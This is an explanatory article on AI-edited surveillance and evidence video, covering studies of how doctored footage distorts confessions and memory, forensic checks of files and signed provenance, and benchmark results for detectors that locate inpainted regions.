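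The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans. Added tumours became easier to recognize, partly because one radiologist spotted a pattern that revealed several of them. Removals did not become easier to recognize, and only 2 of 30 judgements about places where a nodule had been were correct. The radiologists also reported 5 removals that had not happened.

The sample was only three readers, and results from CT scans may not apply to security footage. But the readers were experts, spent about ten minutes on each scan and, in the second trial, knew what to look for. Their results also fit the earlier point that removals are harder to check than insertions.

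### Confessing to what a video shows

The Airbnb guest in the earlier example could dispute the photographs because she remembered the apartment, but other experiments suggest that such memories are less reliable than they seem.

In *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, Nash and Wade (2008) filmed 30 students in a quiz on which they gambled with fake money. A green tick on the monitor meant they should take money from the bank, and a red cross meant they should return it. Before each student came back a few hours later, the researchers replaced a green tick in the recording with a red cross, so that the student's genuine movements looked like cheating. An experimenter accused all the students of taking money they should have returned, showed the altered clip to half of them, and told the other half only that a video existed.

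All 30 participants signed a confession. To find out whether they also believed it, a researcher posing as another participant asked them in a waiting room what had happened. Of the 15 who had seen the clip, 10 fully believed they had done it and 5 thought they might have. Of the 15 who had only heard about the clip, 9 fully believed they had done it, 1 thought they might have, and 5 didn't believe they had.

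A single mistake is easy to believe, so in a second experiment researchers accused 30 new students of making the mistake three times. All but two signed. This time, 11 of the 15 students who saw the video fully believed they had done it, compared with 2 of the 15 who didn't see it.

Seeing the video affected belief, but nearly everyone in both groups confessed, so the claim that a video existed was enough to get a signature. Nash and Wade didn't accuse any group without mentioning a video, and they acknowledge that they can't say how many people would have confessed anyway. The groups were also small, and the difference in full belief between them was slight in the first experiment but large in the second.

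### Signing a statement against someone else

A follow-up experiment included the missing comparison. Wade, Green and Nash (2010), in *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?*, seated each participant beside a member of the research team posing as another player. They later altered the recording so that this person appeared to cheat. They asked participants to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating, and warned them that the statement could be used in disciplinary action.

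The University of Warwick's *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts* reports that 60 participants, in three equal groups, were told to sign only if they had seen the cheating themselves. Nearly 40% of those who watched the altered video signed at the first request, and another 10% at the second. Only 10% of those who had merely heard that a video existed signed, as did about 5% of those who had heard only the accusation. In a group of 20, 5% is one person, so the exact ratios mean little, but the gap is large.

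The signatures don't establish the university's further claim that almost half the viewers were prepared to believe the video over what they had seen. Someone might sign because the video seemed conclusive, without remembering any cheating. Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2018) argue that false beliefs and false memories are different in kind and that researchers should report them separately. A signed statement harms the accused person whether it rests on a false belief or a false memory.

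### Memory after a labelled edit

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested memory more directly, using AI edits. Two hundred people viewed 24 photographs, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then viewed a second set. Depending on the group, this set contained the same photographs, the same photographs with 12 changed by Photoshop's AI, or five-second AI videos made from either the unedited or the edited photographs. The edits included removing uniforms and adding a military vehicle. Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs.

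| Second set | Wrong memories, out of 12 | Confidence in them, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Videos of the same photographs | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Edited photographs | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Videos of edited photographs | 4.6 | 5.4 |

People who saw videos of edited photographs gave about twice as many wrong answers as the first group, and were more confident in them. Editing accounts for most of the increase. Turning an edited photograph into a video has a less certain extra effect, because the paper reports no significant difference in wrong memories between people who saw the edited photographs and people who saw videos of them.

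Every group saw the pictures labelled as AI-enhanced, without an explanation of what had changed. The label did not prevent the effect, but the study had no unlabelled group, so it can't show whether the label reduced it. Participants answered within minutes, so the study also doesn't show how long the errors last.

Written descriptions may distort memory as much as video does. Lero, an Irish software research centre, describes a study by Gillian Murphy and colleagues in which people falsely remembered film remakes that never existed. Short text descriptions produced about as many false memories as deepfake clips, which are videos with an AI-swapped face or voice. In the Warwick research, by contrast, seeing a video had more effect than hearing about one. Video may matter more when it contradicts a person's own recent experience, as it did for the Warwick participants.

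### Warnings that people believe

Altered footage can influence viewers even after they are told it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence, and some first read a warning that it was fake. Most people still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule out that the way they framed the task contributed, because some people may have thought they were being asked what the video showed.

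*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports a similar result for a fake witness who accuses someone. Even a specific warning combined with an attack on the witness's credibility removed only about half of the video's effect on perceived guilt. Both studies used spoken claims, so a warning that a bystander has been erased from footage could have a larger or smaller effect.

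### From the laboratory to a real case

Most detection experiments tell people to look for fakes, as *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) points out. Ordinary viewers, such as jurors with no reason to doubt a video, are more like the radiologists in the first CT trial, so they probably notice less than the table suggests. A lawyer who disputes the footage gives jurors a warning, but the radiologists' second trial suggests that warnings help little in spotting removals.

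A court can also replay a clip, slow it down and stop on single frames, whereas Nash and Wade let participants watch the altered clip only twice. More viewing might expose flicker or a sliding background, but none of these experiments tested lay viewers who could study a video frame by frame. In the photograph experiments, people made many mistakes even with unlimited time.

Inpainting has improved since the early studies, so the 2019 figures for missing objects now look optimistic. The confession experiments are less affected, because swapping a symbol on a monitor was already convincing in 2008. Four students in the second experiment became suspicious and had to be replaced, but neither of the two who had seen the video suggested that it was fake. People today know more about AI fakes and may be quicker to reject such a video. The 2026 experiments with explicit warnings suggest that this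 awareness would weaken the video's influence without removing it.

The largest difference between these experiments and real cases is the stakes. Nash and Wade's students risked a £6 payment over what could have been an honest mistake. Someone accused of robbery has far more reason to refuse to sign a confession, so the study's near-universal confession rate should not be applied to police interviews. But high stakes don't always prevent false confessions. Kassin and colleagues (2025) review how police questioning leads innocent people to confess, and report that a confession can then corrupt other evidence and make a conviction more likely. The difference in stakes is smaller for witnesses, who risk less than suspects, and Wade and colleagues told their witnesses that someone else could face discipline.

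An altered video can affect a case even if no court admits it as evidence. Wade told Live Science that fabricated evidence could interfere with justice if someone showed it to potential witnesses. Later proving the video false would not restore what a witness remembered before seeing it. A statement taken before the witness saw any footage would at least preserve an earlier account to compare with later testimony.

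## Checking a recording's file and history

Viewers' impressions of a clip are weak evidence, so an examiner usually checks the file and its history before analyzing the pixels. An early copy is valuable because there has been less opportunity to alter it.

*Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* is an American guide to this work from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for forensic examiners. The 2024 edition was still listed in SWGDE's *Current Documents* in the summer of 2026. The guide leaves the exact order of tests to the examiner and advises examiners to learn only as much about the case as they need. An examiner who knows that the suspect has confessed, for example, might judge an ambiguous shadow differently.

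### The earliest copy and the recorder

Security recorders overwrite old footage, so the examiner should secure the earliest copy first. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Data Acquisition from Digital Video Recorders* recommends copying from the recorder itself, because a remote connection may deliver a smaller or more compressed picture. The copy should be in the recorder's own (native) format, with a second export in an open format such as MP4 if time allows. The UK government's *Recovery and Acquisition of Video Evidence* likewise tells police to retrieve native files and make a master exhibit from them.

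Many native formats are proprietary, so only the manufacturer knows the full specification. According to SWGDE, it is almost impossible to edit such a recording and save it again in the same format. A native file is therefore good evidence that nobody altered the video after the recorder stored it. But if a fast removal program changed the camera's feed on its way to the recorder, the recorder would store the altered scene in a normal native file.

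Open formats give less protection. Someone could edit an MP4 file on a computer and put it back on the device before an examiner collects it.

### Hashes

A hash is a number that a program computes from all the data in a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit number, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different result. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Maintaining the Integrity of Imagery* (2024) recommends computing the hash before and after copying. If the two values match, the copy is identical to its source.

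Comparing hashes can reveal only changes made after the first hash. Suppose a shop owner removes a puddle from a video at 11:00 and gives the file to an investigator, who hashes it at 12:05. If every later copy matches, the hashes show that nobody has changed the file since 12:05, but they can't reveal that the owner edited it earlier. As Crime Scene Investigator Network's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* puts it, a hash "cannot demonstrate the veracity of the scene".

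Two files with different hashes can still contain the same pictures, because changing a title or date field also changes the hash. An examiner can check this by hashing only the decoded video of each file. If those hashes match, the difference is elsewhere in the file.

### File structure and metadata

A video file is a container that holds compressed pictures, sound and information about both. An MP4 file, for example, consists of nested blocks, including one for the compressed data and one for an index. Cameras and editing programs arrange these blocks differently, and editing software may reorder, add or delete blocks.

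The examiner needs test recordings from the same device as the questioned recording, or at least the same model. SWGDE recommends trying every variation of the camera's settings and every way of getting a file off the device. Otherwise the examiner could mistake a normal difference between a direct download and a shared copy for a sign of tampering.

Metadata is the descriptive information in the file, such as the recording time, the camera model and the software that last saved it. Video has no common metadata standard like EXIF for photographs, and anyone can change the fields without affecting playback. SWGDE advises examiners to read them with more than one tool and never to rely on them alone. If the metadata names an editing program, that program probably handled the file, but the name doesn't show what the user did with it.

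A US prison video released in 2025 illustrates the difference. The Department of Justice and the FBI published almost 11 hours of what they called "full raw" surveillance footage from near the cell of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in custody in 2019. PetaPixel's *Metadata Reveals Epstein Security Video Was Edited, Wired Finds* (2025) reports that two independent forensics experts examined the file for the magazine WIRED and found traces of Adobe Premiere Pro, a video editing program. Someone had apparently assembled the file from at least two clips and saved it several times before export. WIRED's follow-up article, *The FBI's Jeffrey Epstein Prison Video Had Nearly 3 Minutes Cut Out* (Mehrotra), adds that about 2 minutes and 53 seconds were missing from one of the clips.

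Other outlets repeated these findings but relied on WIRED's analysis and didn't confirm it independently. The metadata contradicts the description of the video as raw, but WIRED cautioned, in a passage quoted by The Western Journal, that the metadata "does not prove deceptive manipulation" and that someone may only have joined two clips for release. The reported edits are joins and cuts between frames, and none of the reports describes inpainting. An examiner would need the source clips to find out what the missing stretch showed. The Daily Beast's *Full Raw Epstein Clip Released by Trump's DOJ Was Likely Edited* reports an expert's view that a court would not accept the released file as evidence.

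### Signs of re-encoding

When a program saves an edited video, it normally compresses the pictures again. Compression rounds numbers that describe the picture, and rounding twice can leave a pattern. Suppose the camera rounds to multiples of 5 and the editing program then rounds to multiples of 3. The values 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 become

0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24, 30

and the multiples 3, 12, 18 and 27 never occur. A video compressed only once with steps of 3 would normally contain those values too. Regular gaps of this kind therefore suggest an earlier round of compression.

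The frames can also show traces of re-saving. To save space, most video formats store a complete picture only at intervals and record changes for the frames in between. If a second program saves the video again with a different interval, a frame that was complete in the first version may still stand out. SWGDE's test compares the block types in each frame with the pattern the file should follow.

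Re-encoding is very common in genuine footage. It can happen when someone exports a clip from a recorder, trims it, sends it through a messaging app or blurs a bystander's face. A re-encoded file is not the camera's original, but it may still show exactly what the camera recorded. The absence of re-encoding traces is also weak evidence, since strong later compression can hide them.

### Other copies, cameras and logs

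If the examiner has two copies of the same footage, a program can subtract one from the other. Compression might leave differences of one to three brightness levels across the frame. A difference of 40 levels in a person-shaped area would be strong evidence that the copies show different scenes. But if both copies come from the same altered file, the subtraction will show nothing unusual.

A second camera avoids that problem, although its clock may be wrong. SWGDE recommends comparing the recorder's clock with an accurate time source and noting the difference without resetting the clock. If the recorder shows 14:07:30 when the true time is 14:03:10, it is 4 minutes and 20 seconds fast. An event it stamped 22:15:00 therefore happened at 22:10:40, if the error has stayed the same.

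Another camera might show a man leaving the lobby at 22:10:40 and entering a corridor 10 metres long. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, he should reach the far end about 7 seconds later. If the corridor video shows nobody, someone may have edited him out. This check can work even if he stood still in the corridor and the altered video has no other view of the wall behind him.

Examiners should also export or photograph the recorder's system logs. An entry may show that someone exported the video at 23:40, but not what happened to the exported copy. A log without entries doesn't prove that nobody accessed the system, because the recorder may not have logged every action.

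After these checks, SWGDE allows examiners to conclude that the file is consistent with an original, that it is inconsistent with one, or that the result is inconclusive. It tells examiners to avoid language that implies certainty unless they are describing a known alteration.

### Signed provenance

An ordinary hash is useful only if someone recorded it before any alteration. Signed provenance addresses this by having the camera or program create the hash and sign it. The main standard comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and works as follows:

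1. The camera or program computes a hash of the file's content.
2. It writes the hash into a manifest, a record that can also list the device, the time and any edits.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold.

Anyone can then compute the hash again and use the matching public key to check the signature. If someone has changed a protected part of the file, the new hash won't match the one in the manifest.

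Ordinary handling also breaks this link. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) lists re-encoding, resizing, screenshots and uploads to online platforms among the things that remove or invalidate a manifest. A missing or broken signature on a clip from social media is therefore not a sign of forgery.

A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since someone signed it with that key, but not that the scene was real. SWGDE gives the example of a camera-original file in which people acted out a script. A camera that films a screen would also produce a valid signature for whatever was playing. An editing program can sign its own exports, so an altered video may have a valid signature. The examiner therefore has to check who signed the file and at what stage.

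Some cameras sign video as they record. Sony's PXW-Z300, a camcorder released in 2025, can add C2PA signatures to video files. Axis Communications, which makes security cameras, has an open-source system for signing video inside the camera. For a body camera, the examiner has to find out whether that model signs its recordings and whether the feature was on. SWGDE recommends noting the state of any such feature and asking the manufacturer for documentation. If a police system hashes body-camera files only when they reach a server, the hash can't reveal changes made before then.

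Most disputed footage will have no signature. *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (Tayfor, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) points out that signatures and watermarks have to be in place at the time of recording, and that most videos have neither.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

If a platform has stripped the manifest from a file, a watermark or a fingerprint may help recover the manifest. A watermark is hidden in the pixels and carries a key that points to the registered original. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the picture and looks up in a registry. Unlike a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, it should stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture.

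In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a company that develops provenance software, published a benchmark of openly available methods that the company had not developed. For the video tests, they cropped, compressed, rotated and otherwise altered copies of 120 registered clips. The Video Seal watermark still passed a test for the expected key in 92% of the copies. Four fingerprinting methods each recognized between 54% and 64% of the same copies.

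False matches matter because they give a recording someone else's history. TrustMark, an image watermark that hides 100 bits, comes in four variants. Depending on the variant, its own detector reported a watermark in at least one of four versions of 5.9 to 15.3% of unmarked images. Comparing the bits with the key that the examiner expects is much safer. If unmarked images produce random bits, the chance that at least 74 of the 100 match a given key is

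P = Σᵢ₌₇₄¹⁰⁰ C(100, i) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁷

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 100. None of the 85 unmarked images in the test reached this threshold.

A fingerprint lookup compares the picture with every entry in the registry, so even a low error rate can produce false matches. With N entries and a false-match probability p per comparison, the expected number is N·p. At p = 10⁻⁷, a registry of ten million entries would return an average of one false match per unregistered picture.

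### Matches after a partial edit

A simple fingerprint shows why a match is poor evidence that footage is unaltered. Suppose a program divides a frame into an 8 by 8 grid and writes 1 for each cell brighter than the average and 0 for the others, giving 64 bits. Removing a person who fills two cells would usually change at most two bits, though it also shifts the average slightly and so may flip cells close to it. If the registry accepts up to five differing bits, the altered frame would usually still match.

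The benchmark tested this on still images, mostly of products for sale. Kazempourradi and colleagues made 6,000 edited images from 500 originals, changing 1, 3, 10 or 25% of the picture. The edits included pasted objects, new text, changed colours, and areas filled in by LaMa, the inpainting network described earlier.

SSCD, a network trained to recognize copied images, still matched 99% of images to their originals when 1% of the picture had been edited, and 33% when 25% had been edited. In a video frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, 1% is an area of 144 by 144 pixels, large enough for a face or a gun. Kazempourradi and colleagues warn that a fingerprint which tolerates edits is "by design, not a tamper detector", but someone could easily mistake a match for proof that the picture is unchanged.

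A surviving watermark has the same limitation, because TrustMark's key often remained readable after someone pasted text or an emoji over part of the picture.

The match is still useful because it can lead the examiner to the original. A program can then align the two pictures and mark where they differ. The benchmark scored this with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of marked pixels that were really edited and R is the share of edited pixels that the program marked. A perfect result is 1. On the 3,000 edited images used for this test, the best method scored 0.75 with the original always available. The table shows how the score fell when a fingerprint had to find the original first.

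| Fingerprint | Original ranked first | F1 for locating the edit |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 97.6% | 0.73 |
| DINOv2-S, a general image network | 92.7% | 0.69 |
| PDQ, a simpler code from Meta | 70.7% | 0.53 |
| ISCC, an international standard code | 49.3% | 0.35 |

Inpainting with LaMa was the hardest edit to locate, with an F1 score of 0.56 even when the original was available, compared with 0.93 for replaced text. A good fill of a plain background changes few pixels noticeably, so comparing an altered frame with its original may reveal only part of the filled area.

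People can also forge matches. The researchers made 60% of unrelated test images match a chosen original under SSCD by changing pixels by no more than 4 brightness levels out of 255. They conclude that examiners should use a match to find a possible original, never as evidence that the content is authentic.

### Codes in the light

Noise-coded illumination marks the light in a scene, so any camera that films there records the mark. Signatures and watermarks, by contrast, depend on the camera or on software that handles the file. In noise-coded illumination, a lamp varies its brightness very slightly in a secret pattern that looks like random noise to anyone without the code. Peter Michael, Abe Davis and colleagues at Cornell University presented the method in 2025 in *Noise-Coded Illumination for Forensic and Photometric Video Analysis*.

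In a simplified version, the code cₜ is +1 or −1 in each frame, with equally many of both. If a lamp adds 100 brightness levels to a wall and varies by 2%, while other lights add 50, the camera records 152 or 148. The examiner multiplies each frame's value yₜ by the code and takes the average over T frames:

(1/T) Σ yₜ·cₜ = (152 − 148)/2 = 2

Dividing by 0.02 gives 100, the lamp's contribution. Random sensor noise of 5 levels would add an error of only about 0.3 (5/√250) to the average over 250 frames.

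A wall invented by a program won't normally follow the code, so its average should be close to 0. Copying the real wall from six frames earlier doesn't solve the forger's problem, because the copied pixels carry the code for the wrong moment. The method could therefore reveal even a fill that looks exactly like the true background.

The method works only where someone installed coded lamps before the event and kept the code secret. A corner that the lamp doesn't reach would also give an average near 0, and strong sunlight or heavy compression can mask the signal.

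### The European marking duty

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The Act doesn't prescribe a technique or a minimum success rate. Kazempourradi and colleagues report that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. That deadline has passed, so the requirement now covers both older and newer systems.

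The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the material. Removing dust would probably qualify, but removing a person from a scene probably wouldn't. The duty also applies to the system's provider, so someone can still use a program whose developer ignores the rule, or remove the mark afterwards.

A mark shows that an AI system probably processed the file, but not which part changed. The label on the Vancouver police photograph, for example, did not point to the banknotes. A missing mark proves little, since ordinary camera footage doesn't have one either.

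## Finding a filled region in the picture

Most disputed footage has no signature, watermark or coded light to check, so the examiner has to look for traces of a fill in the pixels. The examiner steps through single frames, enlarges them and measures how each area moves. *Physics Aware Video Instance Removal Benchmark* (2026) tests removal programs on scenes with mirrors and strong reflections. Its raters score separately whether the object is gone, whether the fill is stable and whether anything else has changed. An examiner can search a suspect clip for the same kinds of fault.

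### Visible and measurable signs

Each sign in the table has a likely cause in the filling process, but genuine footage can show it too.

| Sign | Filling step that can cause it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow or reflection without an owner | The mask covered only the object. | The owner is outside the frame or above the ground. |
| Near and far background moving at the same speed | The program moved the whole fill along one smooth flow. | The camera turned without changing position. |
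| Texture that slides against its surroundings | Small flow errors added up over many frames. | Compression dragged faint texture along with something that moved. |
| Flicker or sudden jumps | The program filled frames or groups of frames separately. | Lamps flickered, or compression refreshed the picture. |
| Missing or frozen grain | The program averaged frames, copied one frame repeatedly or drew a smooth surface. | The camera reduced noise, or compression removed it. |

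On level ground, a standing person's shadow begins at their feet, so a person standing outside the frame can't have cast a shadow that begins in the middle of an empty pavement. A hanging sign or a bird outside the frame could have, because its shadow begins away from it. An examiner can also estimate the height of a missing person or object from the length of the shadow. With the sun 30° above the horizon, a person 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow of 1.8/tan 30°, or about 3.1 metres.

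Parallax is the difference in how far near and far things shift when the camera moves. If the camera moves sideways by T metres, a still point at distance Z shifts across the picture by

shift = f·T/Z

where f is again the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and a movement of 0.1 metres, a lamp post 2 metres away shifts by 50 pixels and a wall 5 metres away by 20. Suppose a removed person hid parts of both. A flow that changes smoothly across the hole might move the lower half of the post by 35 pixels, so the post would break where it enters the fill. Fixed security cameras produce no parallax, which rules this test out for much disputed footage.

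Flicker is more suspicious when it is confined to one patch of the picture. Compression can also cause flicker, but it tends to refresh the whole frame at once, at points that can be found in the file's structure. A lamp can make a single corner flicker, but it does so regularly. On a 50-hertz supply, a lamp can brighten 100 times a second. At 30 frames a second, that is 3⅓ cycles per frame, so the pattern of brightness repeats every three frames.

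Grain is easiest to measure on a still surface. If sensor noise has a typical size (standard deviation) of 3 brightness levels, the difference between two frames is typically 3√2, or about 4.2. If a program copied the same source frame into both frames, their noise is identical and the difference is 0. If it averaged two source frames equally, the noise within each filled frame shrinks to 3/√2, or about 2.1. However, video compression often repeats a block from the previous frame, so an untouched wall in security footage can also have grain that doesn't change between frames. Test recordings from the same camera can show whether that is normal for it.

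### Compression residue and noise residue

A learned detector searches for such traces automatically. Its developer trains a network on filled videos with known masks, and the network then gives each pixel of a new video a probability that it belongs to a fill. Researchers usually score the resulting map by intersection over union:

IoU = area both marked and filled / area marked or filled

If the filled region has 100 pixels and the detector marks 100 pixels, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80/120, or 67%, and the F1 score is 80%.

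Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Video Inpainting Detection*, presented VIDNet, which they describe as the first learned detector for video inpainting. It receives each frame together with a map of compression residue,

residue = |frame − recompressed frame|

Suppose compression rounds values to multiples of 5. An area that has already been compressed contains values such as 15 and 20, which don't change when it is compressed again. A newly filled area might contain 17 and 18, which would each change by 2. Sharp edges in genuine pictures also change a lot, so VIDNet uses the ordinary frame as well as these differences.

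VIDNet then compares each position with its neighbours from four directions. For the comparison from left to right, it mixes the features f at position k with those to the left:

new f[k] = (1 − A[k])·f[k] + A[k]·f[k−1]

where training determines how the network sets the weight A. A fill takes much of its content from its surroundings, and these comparisons should expose places where it doesn't quite match them. The last part of the network carries information forward from earlier frames, so it can use changes over time.

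Zhou and colleagues filled the DAVIS videos with three methods and trained VIDNet on two of them at a time. The table shows VIDNet's IoU on each method, first for the two training runs that included the method and then for the run that left it out.

| Filling method | In training | Not in training |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Video Inpainting* | 0.62 and 0.58 | 0.30 |
| *Onion-Peel Networks* | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.23 |
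| A copy-and-paste network | 0.84 and 0.75 | 0.67 |

Leaving a method out of training cut the score by about half or more for two of the three methods. An examiner rarely knows which program someone used, so the right-hand column is more relevant. Two older detectors, which used fixed rules to look for irregular noise and irregular traces of the camera's colour filter, scored 0.10 or less on all three.

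TruVIL and ViLocal are trained to detect noise. A high-pass filter keeps fine variation and discards the rest, for example by subtracting the average of a pixel's neighbours. A real pixel of 124 between neighbours of 121 and 119 leaves a residue of 4, while a pixel of 121 in a smooth fill, between neighbours of 120 and 121, leaves 0.5. TruVIL, described in *Trusted Video Inpainting Localization via Deep Attentive Noise Learning* (2024), extracts noise at several scales and combines it with the picture.

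ViLocal takes five consecutive frames and produces a map of the filled region in the middle one. According to *Video Inpainting Localization with Contrastive Learning* (2024), training has two stages. The first uses contrastive learning, which pulls the features of filled pixels towards each other and pushes them away from those of real pixels. The second trains the part of the network that produces the map.

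### Connecting distant parts of a frame

A detector has to examine small areas closely to find fine traces, but it may only find a mismatch in lighting by comparing opposite sides of the frame. Comparing every small patch with every other one takes a great deal of computation at high resolution. *RelayFormer* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cuts each video frame into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels and gives each tile two short lists of numbers, called relay tokens. The tokens collect information within their tile, exchange it with the tokens of other tiles and frames, and bring the result back.

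On MOSE100, a test set of 100 filled videos, connecting the tiles within each frame raised F1 from 0.612 to 0.675. Connecting the frames as well raised it only to 0.688. Most of the useful evidence therefore came from single frames, at least for this detector, which looks at just four frames at a time.

RelayFormer was poor at finding filled regions in video when it was trained only on altered photographs. That version scored an F1 of 0.08 on MOSE100, while a version trained on filled videos scored 0.69. Good results on photographs are therefore little reason to trust a detector on a disputed video.

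### The AINPAINT collection

Training and testing these detectors requires many filled videos with exact masks. In *AINPAINT*, Montibeller, Boato and Verdoliva (2026) started with 312 clips at 432 by 240 pixels and removed objects from every clip with nine methods: OPN (the onion-peel network), STTN, FGVC, DSTT, CoCoCo, LDVI, FuseFormer, GMCNN and DiffuEraser.

Each result comes in nine variants. One is the raw output, and two have gone through programs that smooth away flicker. The other six are compressed copies of these three, in the common video formats H.264 and HEVC. This gives 9 × 9 × 312 = 25,272 filled videos, plus 2,808 versions of the genuine clips with the same processing. Without the processed genuine clips, a detector could learn to recognize compression instead of inpainting.

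Montibeller and colleagues also built two detectors on the image network DINOv2. One uses only image features, and the other also uses unusual motion found from optical flow. They report that adding motion helps under some kinds of processing, but that image features alone are preferable under others.

AINPAINT's nine methods include the diffusion models CoCoCo and DiffuEraser, but not the newer MiniMax-Remover, ROSE or VACE, so good results on it don't show how often a detector would find fills made with those three. Its frames are also small, with a twentieth of the pixels of a full-HD frame.

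### Comparing a region with what its surroundings predict

In November 2026, Lin, Shen and colleagues presented a detector in *VICA* that hides part of a clip, predicts the hidden part from the rest and compares the prediction with the actual footage. It uses V-JEPA 2.1, an existing video model, to predict features instead of pixel colours.

VICA divides 16 frames into 8 time steps and each step into a 24 by 24 grid, which makes 4,608 cells. The first pass hides 20% of the cells in the first half of the clip and 80% in the second half. The second pass hides the cells that the first left visible. The model therefore predicts every cell once while it is hidden, partly from frames some distance away in time.

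For each cell, let P be the predicted features and Y the observed ones. VICA calculates three differences for each pair of neighbouring time steps, 1 and 2:

same step: P₁ − Y₁ and P₂ − Y₂

forward: P₂ − Y₁

backward: P₁ − Y₂

The forward and backward differences include the actual change between the steps, so they can expose motion that doesn't fit. If a feature's predicted values at two steps are 4 and 5 and its observed values are 4 and 6, the same-step differences are 0 and −1, the forward difference is 1 and the backward difference is −2. Genuine footage also produces such differences, because no model predicts everything, so a small network learns which patterns of differences indicate an edit.

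Lin and colleagues trained all the detectors on two filling methods, OPN and STTN, and tested them on eight of the nine methods in AINPAINT, all except DiffuEraser. The table gives IoU as a percentage. The last column gives the share of cells in genuine clips that each detector wrongly marked as filled.

| Detector | OPN | STTN | FuseFormer | FGVC | CoCoCo | Average of eight | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
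| ViLocal | 31 | 22 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 4.97% |
| TruVIL | 40 | 18 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 15 | 6.94% |
| RelayFormer | 83 | 78 | 76 | 60 | 18 | 57 | 1.32% |
| AINPAINT's detector | 82 | 82 | 83 | 69 | 24 | 69 | 1.07% |
| VICA | 85 | 82 | 80 | 60 | 64 | 73 | 0.39% |

FuseFormer was not used in training, but it is an attention network much like STTN, and the three best detectors found its fills easily. Every detector in the table except VICA did worst on CoCoCo, which is a diffusion model. VICA reached 64% on CoCoCo but only 42% on LDVI, so the average of 73% combines very different results for different programs.

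VICA also had the advantage of training on nearly 28,000 complete videos, about half genuine and half generated, in addition to the filled clips. A version trained without them averaged 71% and wrongly marked 1.15% of genuine cells, slightly more than AINPAINT's detector. Much of VICA's lead, and all of its lead in false alarms, therefore comes from the additional videos. The prediction step still helped, since features from the same video model, used directly without predictions, gave an IoU of 65%.

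These scores are calculated by cell, and a cell counts as filled if it contains even one edited pixel, so they are not comparable with scores calculated by pixel. Scores also depend on the training material. On MOSE100, ViLocal averaged 0.49 in the comparison by Huang and colleagues but 0.19 in the one by Lin and colleagues, who counted by cell and used different training clips. RelayFormer scored higher in the second comparison, with 0.73 against about 0.55 in the first. An examiner who cites a detector's published score should check that it belongs to the trained version the examiner used.

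### Marked cells in a genuine clip

VICA's false-positive rate of 0.39% sounds negligible, but each clip has 4,608 cells:

0.0039 × 4,608 ≈ 18

VICA therefore marks about 18 cells in an average genuine clip of 16 frames. AINPAINT's detector would mark about 49 and ViLocal about 229. A minute of video at 25 frames a second has about 94 such clips, so VICA would mark around 1,700 cells even if the video were unaltered.

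A few coloured squares on a map are therefore normal. Lin and colleagues found that the false marks were scattered, mostly in plain areas such as the sky beside a meerkat and the water near a boat, where the surroundings give the model little to predict from. But fills often show plain surfaces too, such as a wall or pavement. A compact group of coloured squares that follows one outline from frame to frame would be much more significant than the same number scattered across the clip.

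The rate per cell doesn't give the share of genuine clips that would raise an alarm. An average of 18 flagged cells per clip could come from 18 in every clip, or from 180 in one clip out of ten and none in the rest. To judge a whole recording, an analyst has to choose a rule, such as a minimum size for a connected group of flagged cells, and measure how often genuine clips trigger it.

### Compression and reduced resolution

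Compression removes much of the fine variation that detectors use. If it rounds residues to the nearest multiple of 5, the residues of −1, 1 and 2 in a real wall and the residues of 0 in a fill all become 0. Montibeller and colleagues name this as a weakness of earlier detectors, and Huang and colleagues make the same criticism of VIDNet's compression residue.

Lin and colleagues repeated their test on the compressed AINPAINT clips. VICA's IoU fell from 73% to 61% with both H.264 and HEVC. AINPAINT's detector fell from 69% to 57% with H.264 and 54% with HEVC, and RelayFormer lost 28 to 34 points. These clips were compressed only once, at a moderate setting. A clip that has gone through several apps may be more degraded, so an empty map from such a copy is weak evidence that the footage is genuine. A detector is most likely to find a filled region in the earliest available copy.

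Shrinking a picture has a similar effect. RelayFormer scored an F1 of 0.45 on a collection of photographs at full size (up to 2958 by 4437 pixels), but 0.35 when the researchers limited them to 1024 by 1024. VICA always reduces video to 384 by 384, so each of its cells covers 80 by 45 pixels of a full-HD frame. A phone 30 pixels wide and 15 high would shrink to about 6 by 5, far smaller than a cell.

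### When a program redraws the whole frame

Locating a filled region relies on a contrast between the fill and its surroundings. Suppose the noise residue is about 3 in real footage and about 1 in generated footage. If a program fills only the hole, an area of 1s stands out among the 3s. If it redraws the whole frame, the residue is about 1 everywhere and the contrast disappears, even if only one person was removed.

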